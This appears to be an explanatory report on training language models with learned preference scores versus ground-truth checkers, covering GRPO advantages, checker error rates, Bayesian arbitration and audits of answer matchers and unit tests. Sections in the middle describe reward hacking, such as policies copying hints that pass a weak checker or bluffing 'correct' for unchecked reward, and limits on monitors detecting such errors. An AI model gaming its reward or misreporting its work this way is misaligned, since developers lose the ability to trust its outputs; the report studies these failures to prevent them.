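# When a Learned Preference Score and a Ground-Truth Checker Disagree, Which Should Win

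## The two signals and what a disagreement between them means

Developers who train a language model by reinforcement learning need to grade its answers automatically, because the model produces far more of them than people could read. Two kinds of grade are widely used. One is a learned score, a number from a second model (the reward model) trained on examples of better and worse answers. The other is the result from a checker, a program that runs tests on code, checks a formal proof or compares a final answer with a reference. Researchers often call this result the ground truth. When the two grades disagree about an answer, developers have to decide which one the training should follow.

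Two invented examples show how the signals can disagree. In the first, a prompt asks for a Python function that removes duplicates from a list and keeps the order. The model returns only the line `list(dict.fromkeys(xs))`, which passes every test, but the reward model scores it below all the other answers to that prompt. In the second, a prompt asks which values of x make 2x − 6 positive. The model works through the steps neatly and ends with "x > 3". The reward model scores this answer highest, but a simple answer matcher rejects it because the reference is "(3, ∞)". *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists intervals versus inequalities among the common notation mismatches that lead real matchers to reject correct answers.

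### How a reward changes a language model

A language model writes text piece by piece, at each point assigning a probability to every possible next piece. Reinforcement learning shifts those probabilities by trial. The model being trained, called the policy, answers a prompt, and a grading procedure returns a number, the reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make well-rewarded answers more likely and badly rewarded ones less likely. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reduces the usual algorithms to the product of the direction in parameter space that makes an answer more likely and a number for how good the answer was. Errors in that number directly affect the update. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) points out that if a checker rejects a correct answer, training penalises the policy for behaviour it should reward.

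"How good" needs a yardstick. Shao, Wang and colleagues introduced a cheap one, group relative policy optimization or GRPO, in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The policy writes several answers to the same prompt, which together form a group, and the algorithm measures each answer against the rest. DeepSeekMath used groups of 64; 8 or 16 is common now. The advantage of answer *i* in a group of *G* answers is

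$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where *r* is the reward and std the standard deviation. (Implementations often add a tiny constant to the denominator so that it never reaches zero.) A positive advantage makes the answer more likely, a negative one less likely.

Suppose the checker accepts only A from a group of four answers. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. A reward model gives the same four answers scores of 2, 3, 0 and −1, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.58.

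| Answer | Checker's reward | Advantage | Learned score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | +1.73 | 2 | +0.63 |
| B | 0 | −0.58 | 3 | +1.26 |
| C | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | −0.63 |
| D | 0 | −0.58 | −1 | −1.26 |

The problem is answer B, which the update makes less likely under the checker's reward but pushes up the most of the four under the learned score. So the choice of signal can determine whether training makes an answer more or less likely.

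If the checker had rejected A as well, all four rewards and their mean would be 0, so every advantage would be 0. The advantages would also be 0 if the checker accepted all four. A group with identical rewards gives the policy nothing to learn from, because no answer scores better or worse than the others. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, proved that with right-or-wrong rewards the strength of GRPO's update on a prompt is exactly the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which is √(k(G − k))/G when k of the G answers pass. For a group of four, that is 0.5 when two pass, 0.43 when one passes, and 0 when all or none pass. On Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with recorded solve rates, they put the share of groups with identical rewards at 44% for groups of eight. *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) discards these groups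 and keeps sampling until the batch is full of groups with both passing and failing answers.

If the checker wrongly rejects the only correct answer in a group, the whole prompt therefore drops out of that training step. This affects hard prompts, since they are the ones with only one correct answer in the group. Xu and colleagues found that, early in training, a widely used matcher accepted no answers for half of the prompts, compared with 35% when language models relabelled the answers.

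Learned scores hardly ever tie, so a reward model gives a training signal for nearly every group. Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) count this among its main benefits in *Hybrid Reinforcement*. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which removes the scale, so scores of 0.02, 0.03, 0 and −0.01 produce almost the same advantages as the scores in the table. If all four answers are equally wrong and the reward model's differences between them are noise, GRPO still produces advantages as large as it would for real differences in quality.

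### How a reward model learns to score

A learned preference score is usually trained on pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a label for the preferred one. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who asks how to reply to a professor about a late assignment. The preferred answer drafts a polite apology with a new deadline, and the other advises, "Just say you were busy". *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that the labels may come from people, another AI model or even a checker.

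To turn such pairs into a score, developers take a language model, add a small output layer that returns a single number, and fit it with the Bradley–Terry model of choice. This model assumes that the chance of preferring one answer to another depends only on the gap between their scores. The loss for one pair is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big)$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y_c* is the chosen answer, *y_r* is the rejected one, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts the difference between their scores into a probability. If the chosen answer scores one point higher, the modelled probability of the label is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31; if it scores one point lower, the probability is 0.27 and the loss is 1.31. Training lowers the average loss by raising the scores of chosen answers relative to those of rejected ones.

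The formula uses only the gap between scores, so adding 100 to every score would change nothing, and a score of 2 has no meaning by itself. This makes "disagreement" less precise than it first appears, because the checker's verdict is a yes or no, while the learned score becomes one only after somebody picks a cut-off. Tao and colleagues tried four cut-offs on one mathematical reward model and got a different mix of wrong acceptances and wrong rejections at each. Comparing answers within a group removes the need for a cut-off, since the signals disagree whenever a rejected answer outscores an accepted one, as B outscores A above.

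The loss also doesn't record why the labeller chose one answer over the other, so the model can learn anything that correlates with the choice. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) argues that on mathematics such models struggle to learn correctness and rely instead on proxies such as "solution detail". The labels may also be flawed. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a labeller may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong.

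### How a checker reaches a verdict

Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) named training on checkers "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" in *Tülu 3*, the report on a family of openly released models. They kept the objective of the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, but replaced the reward model with a function that returned 10 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Their roughly 30,000 prompts covered mathematics problems and instructions with constraints that a program could test. They noted that earlier work had already used answer matching to improve mathematics. They trained with an older algorithm, PPO, and advised against adding a reward model's scores to the checker's reward. DeepSeek-R1 made the approach popular, in combination with GRPO, according to *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies by Gupta and Joshi (2026).

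An answer matcher checks only a solution's final answer, not the working that leads to it. The policy puts that answer in an agreed place, usually a box command, and the program extracts it, standardizes the notation and compares it with the reference. The comparison may require an exact match, allow a numerical tolerance, or use symbolic algebra that treats 1/2 and 0.5 as equal.

For code, the checker runs the program on test inputs and compares the results with the expected outputs. The reward is usually 1 only if every test passes. On hard problems, many groups of sampled programs contain none that passes, so those groups give no training signal. Some developers therefore reward the share of tests passed. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) found no reliable gain from this, because partly passing programs in the same group can pull the policy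 in conflicting directions.

A proof checker such as Lean takes a theorem and a proof, both in a formal language, and verifies that each step follows by the rules of the logic. No other checker gives so strong a guarantee. But as Gupta and Joshi stress, Lean certifies only that the proof establishes the formal statement, and somebody still has to make sure that this statement expresses the intended problem.

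Any of these programs can make two kinds of error, and so can a reward model once it has a cut-off. A false acceptance approves an answer that fails the intended goal, which is what the developer really wants from the answer. A false rejection turns down an answer that meets that goal. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) divides false acceptances by all wrong answers and false rejections by all correct ones, so its false-acceptance rate is not the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Suppose 20 of 100 answers are correct, and a checker rejects 5 of those and accepts 4 of the 80 wrong ones. Its false-rejection rate is 25% and its false-acceptance rate is 5%, but 4 of the 19 answers it accepts, about a fifth, are wrong.

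The two errors also do different harm in training. A false rejection withholds reward from good work, while a false acceptance rewards bad work, and can do so repeatedly. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) observes that when a weak test suite accepts a wrong program, it accepts the same program on every attempt. This can lead to reward hacking, in which the policy raises its reward while doing worse on the intended goal.

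### Conflicts of evidence and conflicts of aims

What a disagreement means depends on what the learned score estimates, and reward models estimate different things. A preference model learns from comparisons of which answer people, or a model standing in for them, like better. A correctness model learns from labels of right and wrong, which often come from a checker. The reward model in the first GRPO runs was a correctness model, since *DeepSeekMath* trained it on rule-based judgments of correctness. Neither the loss function nor the architecture determines which kind a model is. If developers train a model with the Bradley–Terry loss on pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer, the result is a correctness model for this report's purposes.

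A judge is a language model that reads an answer and writes a verdict. It can score preference or check correctness, depending on its instructions. The judge prompt of the chat benchmark MT-Bench, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reproduces, lists accuracy as one of six factors to consider, along with helpfulness, relevance, depth, creativity and level of detail. Tao and colleagues, by contrast, told GPT-4o to decide only whether an answer was equivalent to the reference, and not to solve the problem itself.

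When a correctness model and a checker disagree, they give conflicting evidence about the same fact, so at least one of them is wrong. A trusted audit, such as a mathematician's reading of the solution, can show which. A correctness model can be right when the checker is wrong, even if it learned from a checker's labels. It has seen many correct answers, so it may recognise one in a notation that an answer-matching checker can't parse. But it may also have learned to repeat the checker's errors, in which case its agreement with the checker adds little evidence. Process reward models, which score each step of a solution, also count as correctness models, but their disagreement with a checker doesn't always mean that one of them is wrong. The model may rightly mark down a faulty step while the checker rightly accepts the final number.

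A preference model and a checker may disagree because they measure different things. When a program works but its explanation is hard to follow, a passing check and a low preference score are both accurate. Auditing for correctness won't resolve the disagreement, so somebody has to decide how much clarity is worth. Verma (2026) makes the same distinction in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, saying that preference tuning teaches taste and training against a program teaches judgment. In practice the distinction blurs because people also tend to prefer correct answers. A preference model's low score for a passing program combines some evidence of bugs with some penalty for style, and the score doesn't show how much each contributed.

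| | High learned score | Low learned score |
|---|---|---|
| Checker accepts | The answer is good; or it is wrong in a way that both signals miss, such as a well-presented program with a bug outside the tests | The checker missed a fault; or the reward model undervalues a correct answer in an unusual style; or the answer is correct and poor in some other respect |
| Checker rejects | The answer is correct in a form the matcher can't handle, or the reference is wrong; or the answer is wrong but long, detailed and confident; or readers like it for qualities other than correctness | The answer is bad; or it is correct and both signals turn it down, for instance because the reward model learned from the same checker's mistakes |

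The Python function from the opening could belong to either kind of conflict. The one-liner fails with an error if the list contains other lists. If the task allows such input, the tests missed a real bug and the low score was correct, perhaps by luck. If the task allows only numbers, the function is correct and the only remaining complaint is that it came without an explanation. The inequality is simpler because "x > 3" and "(3, ∞)" describe the same numbers, so the matcher was wrong. If the answer had ended in "x ≥ 3", the two signals could have looked the same, but the reward model would have been wrong.

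"Ground truth" names the checker's role in training and doesn't guarantee that its verdict is right. A wrong program can pass ten tests because ten are too few to expose the error. Gupta and Joshi cite an earlier survey, by Srivastava and Aggarwal, that presents verifiable rewards as effectively eliminating reward hacking, on the ground that a policy cannot trick a compiler or a proof checker. That may be true of the compiler, but the wrong program can pass its tests without tricking it. Someone must also decide what even a flawless checker should check, which Gupta and Joshi describe as "already a choice". A matcher that accepts a lucky guess has made no error if the developer wants the right final number, but the same verdict is a false acceptance if the developer wants valid reasoning.

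## What theory says about trusting two fallible signals

When two signals are evidence about the same fact, Bayes' rule gives the probability that each is right. The calculation requires both signals' error rates and the share of all answers that are correct. Tao and colleagues measured matchers and a reward model on the same 750 answers, to motivate a method that combines the two. Three language models produced the answers by attempting 250 mathematics problems each, chosen because their answers are hard to check automatically.

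The best matcher accepted 68.4% of the correct answers and none of the wrong ones. AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for mathematics, accepted 91.7% of the correct answers but also 46.4% of the wrong ones when a score of 1 or more counted as acceptance. The matcher wrongly rejected 31.6% of the correct answers, which was 16.3% of all answers, so between 51% and 52% of all answers must have been correct.

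Suppose that of 1,000 such answers, 515 are correct and 485 are wrong. Suppose also that the two signals err independently, meaning that within each group, the matcher's verdict doesn't help predict the reward model's. The disputed answers are those that the matcher rejects and the reward model accepts.

| | Cut-off of 1 | Cut-off of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in dispute | 515 × 0.316 × 0.917 = 149 | 515 × 0.316 × 0.624 = 102 |
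| Wrong answers in dispute | 485 × 1 × 0.464 = 225 | 485 × 1 × 0.181 = 88 |
| Share correct | 40% | 54% |

At the lower cut-off, the matcher is more likely to be right. Raising the cut-off to 7, the strictest in the comparison, lowers the reward model's acceptance rates to 62.4% and 18.1% and makes it more reliable than the matcher. A cut-off of 5 gives 51%, which is close to even odds.

The opposite disagreement is easier to resolve. If the matcher accepts an answer and the reward model rejects it, the answer is probably correct, because the matcher accepted none of the roughly 360 wrong answers in the sample. With a sample that small, the true false-acceptance rate could be just under 1%, but even then more than 90% of the answers in such disagreements would be correct.

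### How far the result depends on its inputs

The share of correct answers matters as much as the error rates. If π is that share, the odds that a disputed answer is correct at the lower cut-off are

$$\frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{wrong})} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\times\frac{0.316}{1}\times\frac{0.917}{0.464}$$

The second factor is the evidence from the matcher's rejection and the third is the evidence from the reward model's acceptance. Varying π gives these chances that a disputed answer is correct:

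| Share correct beforehand | 10% | 30% | 51.5% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off of 1 | 6% | 21% | 40% | 59% | 85% |
| Cut-off of 7 | 11% | 32% | 54% | 72% | 91% |

When the checker rejects an answer that the reward model scores highly, the reward model is more likely to be right only if π exceeds 62% at the lower cut-off or 48% at the higher one. On a prompt that the policy rarely solves, the high score is therefore probably a mistake, but false rejections also do the most damage on those prompts.

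The independence assumption may well be false, because unusual notation that makes the matcher reject a correct answer could also lower the learned score. At the lower cut-off, this doesn't change the winner. The reward model misses 43 of the 515 correct answers, and the share correct would range only from 35%, if all 43 were among the matcher's false rejections, to 42%, if none were. At the higher cut-off, the share could be anywhere from 0% to 65%, so the 54% figure depends heavily on the assumption.

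Error rates also don't carry over from one set of answers to another. Gupta and Joshi report a test of the same reward model in which the wrong answers were synthetic corruptions. The model accepted 2.0% of those and rejected 39.2% of the correct answers. With these rates, the calculation above would give a disputed answer a 91% chance of being correct.

It doesn't always make sense to follow the signal that is more likely to be right, either. If rewarding a wrong answer does three times as much harm as withholding reward from a correct one, a developer should overrule the matcher only when the answer is at least 75% likely to be correct. Neither cut-off reaches 75% on these problems.

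### What error rates predict for training

Bayes' rule deals with one answer at a time, whereas training adds up the effects of many thousands of verdicts. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what a checker's errors do to GRPO. They assumed that the chance of an error depends only on whether the answer is correct. A correct answer then earns an average reward of 1 minus the false-rejection rate, and a wrong one earns the false-acceptance rate. The gap between the two is

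$$J = 1 - \text{false-acceptance rate} - \text{false-rejection rate}$$

Statisticians call this Youden's index. It is 1 for a perfect checker and 0 for one that accepts right and wrong answers equally often. Under GRPO, the expected advantage of a correct answer exceeds that of a wrong one by J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. In the simplest version of the model, the probability *p* of a wrong answer changes at the rate

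$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where η is the learning rate. Every other factor is positive, so the sign of J sets the direction. Above zero, accuracy climbs towards 100%, more slowly for a smaller J. At zero the rewards push the policy in no particular direction, and below zero they teach it to give wrong answers. The derivation assumes small training steps and large groups, and it also needs a policy that already solves the prompt some of the time.

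Rad and colleagues tested this by training a 3-billion-parameter model on about 10,000 Python problems and flipping test results at random. They ran each setting five times for 1,410 steps. Accuracy on held-out problems started at about 12.8%.

| J | False-acceptance rate | False-rejection rate | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
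| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |

Learning went in the predicted direction, but the runs were too short to test the stronger claim that every positive J leads to the same final accuracy.

In the two settings with J = 0.3, false acceptances also do more harm than false rejections. Rad and colleagues link this to their convergence rates, but those rates imply the opposite, that late in training error should fall faster when there are no false rejections. Early training offers a better explanation. At an accuracy of 12.8%, their formula gives an advantage gap of 1.56 with only false rejections and 0.68 with only false acceptances, because random acceptances inflate σ. This explanation is tentative too, because the formula does not account for the many groups of eight in which the checker would accept nothing.

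On the hard mathematics problems, J is 0.68 for the matcher and about 0.45 for the reward model at either cut-off. By this measure, the matcher is the better signal to train on alone. But J is nearly the same at the two cut-offs, even though Bayes' rule gave opposite answers for them. J measures how strongly one signal, used as a yes-or-no reward, pushes training on average, so it can't settle a particular disagreement.

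The prediction fails in several known situations. Many developers add a KL penalty, which penalizes the model for drifting away from the starting model. Rad and colleagues show that accuracy then settles at a level that depends on J, and noise lowers the final result. The starting model also matters. Gupta and Joshi cite a run in which Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% of verdicts flipped, although J was 0.4. They also cite a run in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on a mathematics benchmark from random rewards. Researchers still disagree about the cause of that gain, and some suspect that the model had already seen the test problems.

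Errors that follow a pattern are more serious. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) planted such errors in a checker and found that initial error rates didn't predict whether training would stall or collapse.

### Why optimization changes the error rates

An error rate is an average over the answers a policy currently gives, and training changes those answers. Suppose a checker accepts every correct answer and rejects wrong ones unless they use a particular trick. If 5% of wrong answers use the trick at first, J starts at 0.95. But answers with the trick earn as much reward as correct ones, so training can make both more likely. Once 90% of the remaining wrong answers use the trick, J is 0.1, even though the checker has not changed.

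The same thing can happen to a learned score. In the Bayes example, acceptance by the reward model at the lower cut-off roughly doubled the odds that an answer was correct. If the policy learns which features raise the score and 90% of its wrong answers come to pass the cut-off, acceptance multiplies the odds by only 1.02. An audit done before training therefore tends to overstate how reliable the reward signal will be once training begins. Training does not push the policy to exploit a signal left out of the reward, although that signal's error rates can still drift as the answers change.

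*Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) formally defines this risk. A proxy reward is hackable if there are two policies, one of which earns more of the proxy reward but less of the true reward than the other. For example, one policy may give correct answers 60% of the time and wrong answers that pass the checker 10% of the time, while another gives 40% and 50%. The second policy earns more proxy reward, because it passes the checker 90% of the time instead of 70%, but it is right less often. The definition requires only that such a pair exists, not that training moves from the first policy to the second.

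Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, take up that question for a checker that stays fixed and accepts every correct answer. They replace the usual training steps with a continuous movement along the exact gradient of the reward. Let *p* now stand for the probability that the checker accepts an answer, and let *q* be the share of accepted answers that are wrong, which they call the hacked share. The probability of a correct answer is *p*(1 − *q*), and its rate of change is

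$$(1-q)\,\dot p - p\,\dot q$$

where a dot marks a rate of change. The first term is the gain from more acceptances, and the second is the loss as wrong answers take up more of them. Along this path acceptance never falls. Reward hacking in the sense of Skalse and colleagues occurs exactly when the second term exceeds the first at some moment.

A growing hacked share is thus necessary for hacking but doesn't guarantee it. To find out when the share grows, Moya and colleagues sort the answers into correct ones (G), accepted but wrong ones (H) and rejected ones (N). For each group, let *s* be the direction in parameter space that most increases the logarithm of the group's probability. The hacked share grows if and only if

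$$(s_H - s_G)\cdot(s_G - s_N) + q\,\lVert s_H - s_G\rVert^2 > 0$$

The first term, called leakage, is positive when the change that favours correct answers over rejected ones also favours accepted errors over correct answers. When it is negative, it slows hacking. The second term is never negative. Accepted errors contribute to the update in proportion to their share, so hacking can reinforce itself. With a single prompt, one answer of each type and a separate parameter for each answer, the condition for the hacked share to grow is simply that the policy gives the accepted error more often than the correct answer.

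They illustrated the condition in a small simulation in which the checker accepted two thirds of the answers at the start. When 10% of the accepted answers were wrong, correctness improved throughout. With 30% it rose and then fell, and with 50% it fell from the beginning. When they kept the share at 30% and changed only the features of the rejected answers, correctness declined early in one case and not at all in another, so a developer couldn't predict the outcome from the share of wrong answers alone.

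### What the checker's verdicts cannot reveal

Moya and colleagues prove three limits on how well a developer can use training data to find wrong answers that the checker accepted. The limits hold even when the data includes every prompt, answer and verdict, along with the policy's parameters and gradients, and lacks only independent information about correctness.

They first consider whether a monitor can detect wrong answers that the checker accepts. Their argument compares two worlds with the same checker. In one, all accepted answers are correct, and in the other some are wrong. The checker returns the same verdicts in both worlds, so training proceeds identically and produces the same record. A monitor that uses only this record will raise an alarm equally often in both, so its detection rate equals its false-alarm rate.

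Suppose next that the developer knows some accepted answers are wrong and wants to find them. For any labelling of the accepted answers as right or wrong, reversing every label gives a second labelling, and both fit the record. Since the two disagree about every accepted answer, a monitor's prediction for any given answer has at least a one-half chance of being wrong under one of them.

No correction based on the record alone can guarantee fewer accepted errors without also reducing correct answers, even if it doesn't try to identify each error. An update that makes wrong answers rarer under one labelling makes correct answers rarer under its mirror image, and both labellings fit the record. The same limit applies to the KL penalty, which restricts how far the policy moves but not whether it moves towards correct answers.

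These results concern guarantees that must hold for every labelling that fits the verdicts, so a monitor can still work well on a particular task. Anyone who understands a programming task can see that a function with hard-coded test outputs doesn't solve it, and that knowledge rules out most of the labellings. The proofs show only that the knowledge has to come from somewhere other than the checker. The limits remain even if false rejections are allowed, because the labellings that cause them are still possible.

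### How audits change the picture

Audits of accepted answers can supply such knowledge. Moya and colleagues use them in a method called projected audit correction. From the audited errors, it estimates the direction in parameter space that makes accepted errors more likely. The developer could simply push the policy the opposite way, but this might also suppress correct answers that share features with the errors. The method therefore removes the part of the push that lies along the reward gradient:

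$$\dot\theta = g - \lambda P_\perp \nabla p_{H_A}$$

θ is the policy's parameters, *g* is the reward gradient, *p* with the subscript H_A is the probability of audited errors, λ sets the correction's strength, and P⊥ is the projection that removes the component along *g*. After the projection, the correction does not change how fast acceptance grows at that moment. Since every accepted answer is either correct or an error, any probability the correction removes from errors goes to correct answers.

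The theorem requires accurate audits that cover every accepted error the policy might give, and a correction strong enough to outweigh the push from the reward. Partial coverage can also work if the audited errors resemble the rest closely enough for the two directions to agree. The proof assumes the checker never rejects a correct answer. If it does, accepted errors may fall while total correctness also falls, because the policy may give fewer of the correct answers that the checker rejects.

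In the language-model experiment, a model with half a billion parameters had to replace a sequence of digits according to rules, but the checker looked only at the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint that was wrong except for those two digits, so copying it earned full reward. The model first learned from 30% correct answers, 30% copied hints and 40% rejected answers. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the checker accepted 99.4% of its answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. With projected audit correction, correctness reached 97.2% when the method audited all accepted answers and 95.2% when it audited a quarter of them.

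The contrast is striking, but the conditions were favorable. There was only one planted shortcut, the model already knew it, and exact audits took no effort. In a large training run, a quarter of all accepted answers would be far too many for people to read.

### What a learned score has to add

A learned score could stand in for some of those audits if it carries information about correctness that the checker lacks. It does if, among the answers the checker accepts, wrong ones get low scores more often than correct ones. Suppose that 80 of 100 accepted answers are correct, and that 8 of these and 10 of the 20 wrong ones get low scores. A low score then raises the chance that an accepted answer is wrong from 20% to 56%. Suppose instead that the model gives low scores to short answers, which make up a quarter of each group. The chance then stays at 20%, and overruling the checker when scores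 are low would mostly discard correct answers.

What the score adds to the checker depends partly on where its labels come from. A reward model trained from scratch on the checker's verdicts would be computed from the training record, so the impossibility results would cover it. Real reward models start from language models trained on large amounts of mathematics and code, which may help them recognise a fake solution, but training on labels that mark the fake as correct works against that knowledge. Human preference labels come from outside the record, but they add information about correctness only to the extent that the labellers noticed the errors.

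A score that is too weak to overrule the checker may still help choose which answers to audit. Moya and colleagues show that a developer can audit some accepted answers more often than others and still get the right correction on average, by weighting each audited error by the inverse of its chance of selection. Every accepted answer, including those with high scores, must have a known, nonzero chance of being audited. Very small chances make the estimate noisy.

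Older theory reached a similar conclusion for agents in general. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies an agent that sees a false reward in some states. Gupta and Joshi cite its finding that a few corrupted states can bring the agent close to the worst possible result. Without assumptions about the corruption, no learning method can rule this out. One remedy is to let the agent learn about a state's reward from other sources, such as a supervisor's demonstrations. This works if the number of corrupted states is limited and enough sound sources cover each state. For a checker and a learned score, the equivalent condition is that they go wrong on different answers.

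The Bayes calculation multiplied the evidence from the two signals, which is right only if the assumed error rates are right. In *Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources*, Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021) examined what to do when two reward functions conflict because at least one came from a wrong model of its data. Multiplying the evidence can then produce a confident conclusion with little support. They recommend using a broader distribution over possible rewards and having the agent maximize expected reward under it. Their method, which they tested in a toy environment, balances caution against the loss of useful information. GRPO needs a single number for each answer, so the closest counterpart is probably a smaller reward or penalty where the signals conflict.

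### Rewards for claims that no test can confirm

What a policy learns depends on the size of each reward as well as on error rates. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, study a model that must label a program "correct" or "buggy". A test can confirm "buggy" if the model supplies an input on which the program fails, but no set of tests can confirm "correct" in the same way. The paper therefore sets a reward of *b* for "correct", which is given without checking, and a reward of *r* for "buggy" with a valid counterexample.

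A model that calls a buggy program "correct" always earns *b*. If it honestly attempts a counterexample instead, it earns *r* only if the counterexample works, which happens with probability *p*. GRPO favours the answer with the higher average reward, so the model should keep answering honestly if *pr* > *b*. One code model produced valid counterexamples 73.5% of the time before training, so *r* had to be more than 1.36 times *b*.

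The programs that really are correct complicate this. Training on them teaches the model to answer "correct", and the habit spreads to buggy programs. The full condition for a training step to increase honesty is

$$\frac{\tilde p\, r}{b} > 1 + \kappa$$

where κ measures that pull, and *p̃* is the success rate weighted towards programs on which the model still gives both verdicts. The pull fades as the model settles its verdicts on correct programs, so a run can drift towards bluffing at first and recover later. The derivation treats steps as small and replaces the interactions between individual programs with averages. It also leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which would move the threshold.

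Bottman and Oblomkov tested the simple comparison on logic puzzles, code and school mathematics, with models of up to 3.8 billion parameters. No run that started with *pr*/*b* above 1 ended in collapse, which they defined as honest verdicts on at most 20% of the relevant items. Some runs that started slightly below 1 also recovered, because the checker rewarded only valid evidence and the model got better at producing it. To test this explanation, they replaced the checker with random rewards with the same initial average. In nine matched pairs below the threshold, five runs with the checker stayed honest, while all nine with random rewards collapsed. Unlike the fixed error rates in Rad and colleagues' experiments, the success rate here changed during training, which sometimes reversed the outcome.

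Increasing the reward for honesty helped only up to a point. With *pr*/*b* at 3, two code models labeled 45% and 52% of correct programs as correct after 100 steps, down from 80% and 74%.

A learned score could partially check the claim that tests can't confirm. If it screened out half of the bluffs, their average reward would halve, and by the simple comparison *r* would need to be only 0.68 times *b*. Training would then push the policy toward bluffs that still score well, and each one it found would raise the required *r* again.

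## Audits of both signals on fixed sets of answers

Error rates like those in the calculations above come from audits of fixed sets of answers. Gupta and Joshi's survey of such audits concluded that the kind of error a checker makes most often depends mainly on what it checks and who built it. Answer matchers err mostly by rejecting correct work, while unit tests err mostly by accepting wrong work. A high learned score is therefore a stronger reason to doubt a rejection in mathematics than in code.

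### Answer matchers

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three widely used matchers. They took 1,000 problems from each of four mathematics collections, had language models solve them, and asked GPT-4o whether each final answer was equivalent to the reference. Two people repeated this judgment on 1,000 answers and agreed closely with GPT-4o. About 99% or more of the answers the matchers accepted were correct, but the matchers also rejected many correct answers. The table gives the matchers' false-rejection rates on answers from a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model.

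| Matcher | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | WebInstruct-Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERL | 8% | 14% | 11% | 22% | 65% |
| Qwen-Math | 5% | 6% | 6% | 14% | 42% |
| Hugging Face | 5% | 6% | 5% | 12% | 53% |

The last column comes from a separate test on a dataset that includes physics and finance, where correct answers take more varied forms. The VERL matcher, which mostly compares strings, rejected nearly two thirds of the correct answers there. Within mathematics, the matchers rejected correct answers from strong models more often than those from weak ones. Huang and colleagues explain that only strong models solve the complex problems whose answers the matchers misjudge.

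Xu and colleagues looked only at rejections. They had a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model write four answers to each problem in Big-Math, and kept the 226,000 that had a final answer in the required box but failed the matcher. Two language models then compared each answer with the reference. Both judged the answer correct in 38.5% of cases. The researchers read 200 of these answers and disagreed about one. The most common cause of the mistaken rejections was ordinary language in the answer or the reference, followed by formatting and then notation. Among problems from a collection of Chinese school mathematics, more than half of the rejected answers were correct.

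The 38.5% is the share of rejected answers that were correct. Four answers to each of some 250,000 problems make about a million, so if the matcher rightly accepted most of the others, its false-rejection rate, the share of correct answers it rejected, was nearer 10%. That rate is in line with the mathematics columns of the table. When a learned score contradicts a rejection, the 38.5% is the relevant figure, because it gives the chance that a rejected answer is correct before anyone looks at the score.

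*Where the Verifier Fails* needs no judge because it uses answers already known to be correct. It rewrites 4,990 reference answers in ways that can't change their meaning, such as adding a period at the end, so any rejection must be a mistake. The audit covers four matcher configurations and 307,420 verdicts, and scores each configuration only on the kinds of rewrite it is supposed to handle.

| Configuration | Equivalent rewrites accepted |
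|---|---|
| Math-Verify, set to read plain expressions | 53.8% |
| Math-Verify, default setting for LaTeX | 79.9% |
| Exact match, then numerical match, then symbolic algebra | 87.3% |
| String normalizer descended from DeepSeekMath's | 95.2% |

The first two rows show the same library with different settings, which disagreed on 49.9% of the pairs. Whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0% of the default setting's failures, so better text cleaning would remove most of them. The third configuration never rejected an equivalent answer, and its 12.7% shortfall consists entirely of cases in which the program failed to return a verdict. These percentages don't predict how often a matcher would fail in training, because real models don't produce every kind of rewrite equally often.

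The same audit also found that the third configuration accepts some wrong answers when the numbers are large. It allows a relative error of one part in 10,000, so it accepted every answer that was off by one when the reference was 10,000 or more, and none when the reference was smaller. On a counting problem with a large answer, a low learned score could therefore be right even though the matcher accepted the answer.

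All three audits treat the reference answer as correct, but sometimes it is wrong. Xu and colleagues found three problems whose reference answers were wrong during their annotation. A matcher with a wrong reference accepts the wrong answer and rejects the right one, and an audit based on the same reference misses both errors. A reward model that scores the solution without seeing the reference could catch these errors.

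### Unit tests

Researchers can look for a test suite's false acceptances by adding more tests. Gupta and Joshi cite an early example on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems. Expanding its tests 80-fold lowered models' measured success rates, with the largest drops ranging from 19.3% to 28.9% depending on how many attempts counted. The added tests also exposed errors in 11% of the benchmark's reference solutions.

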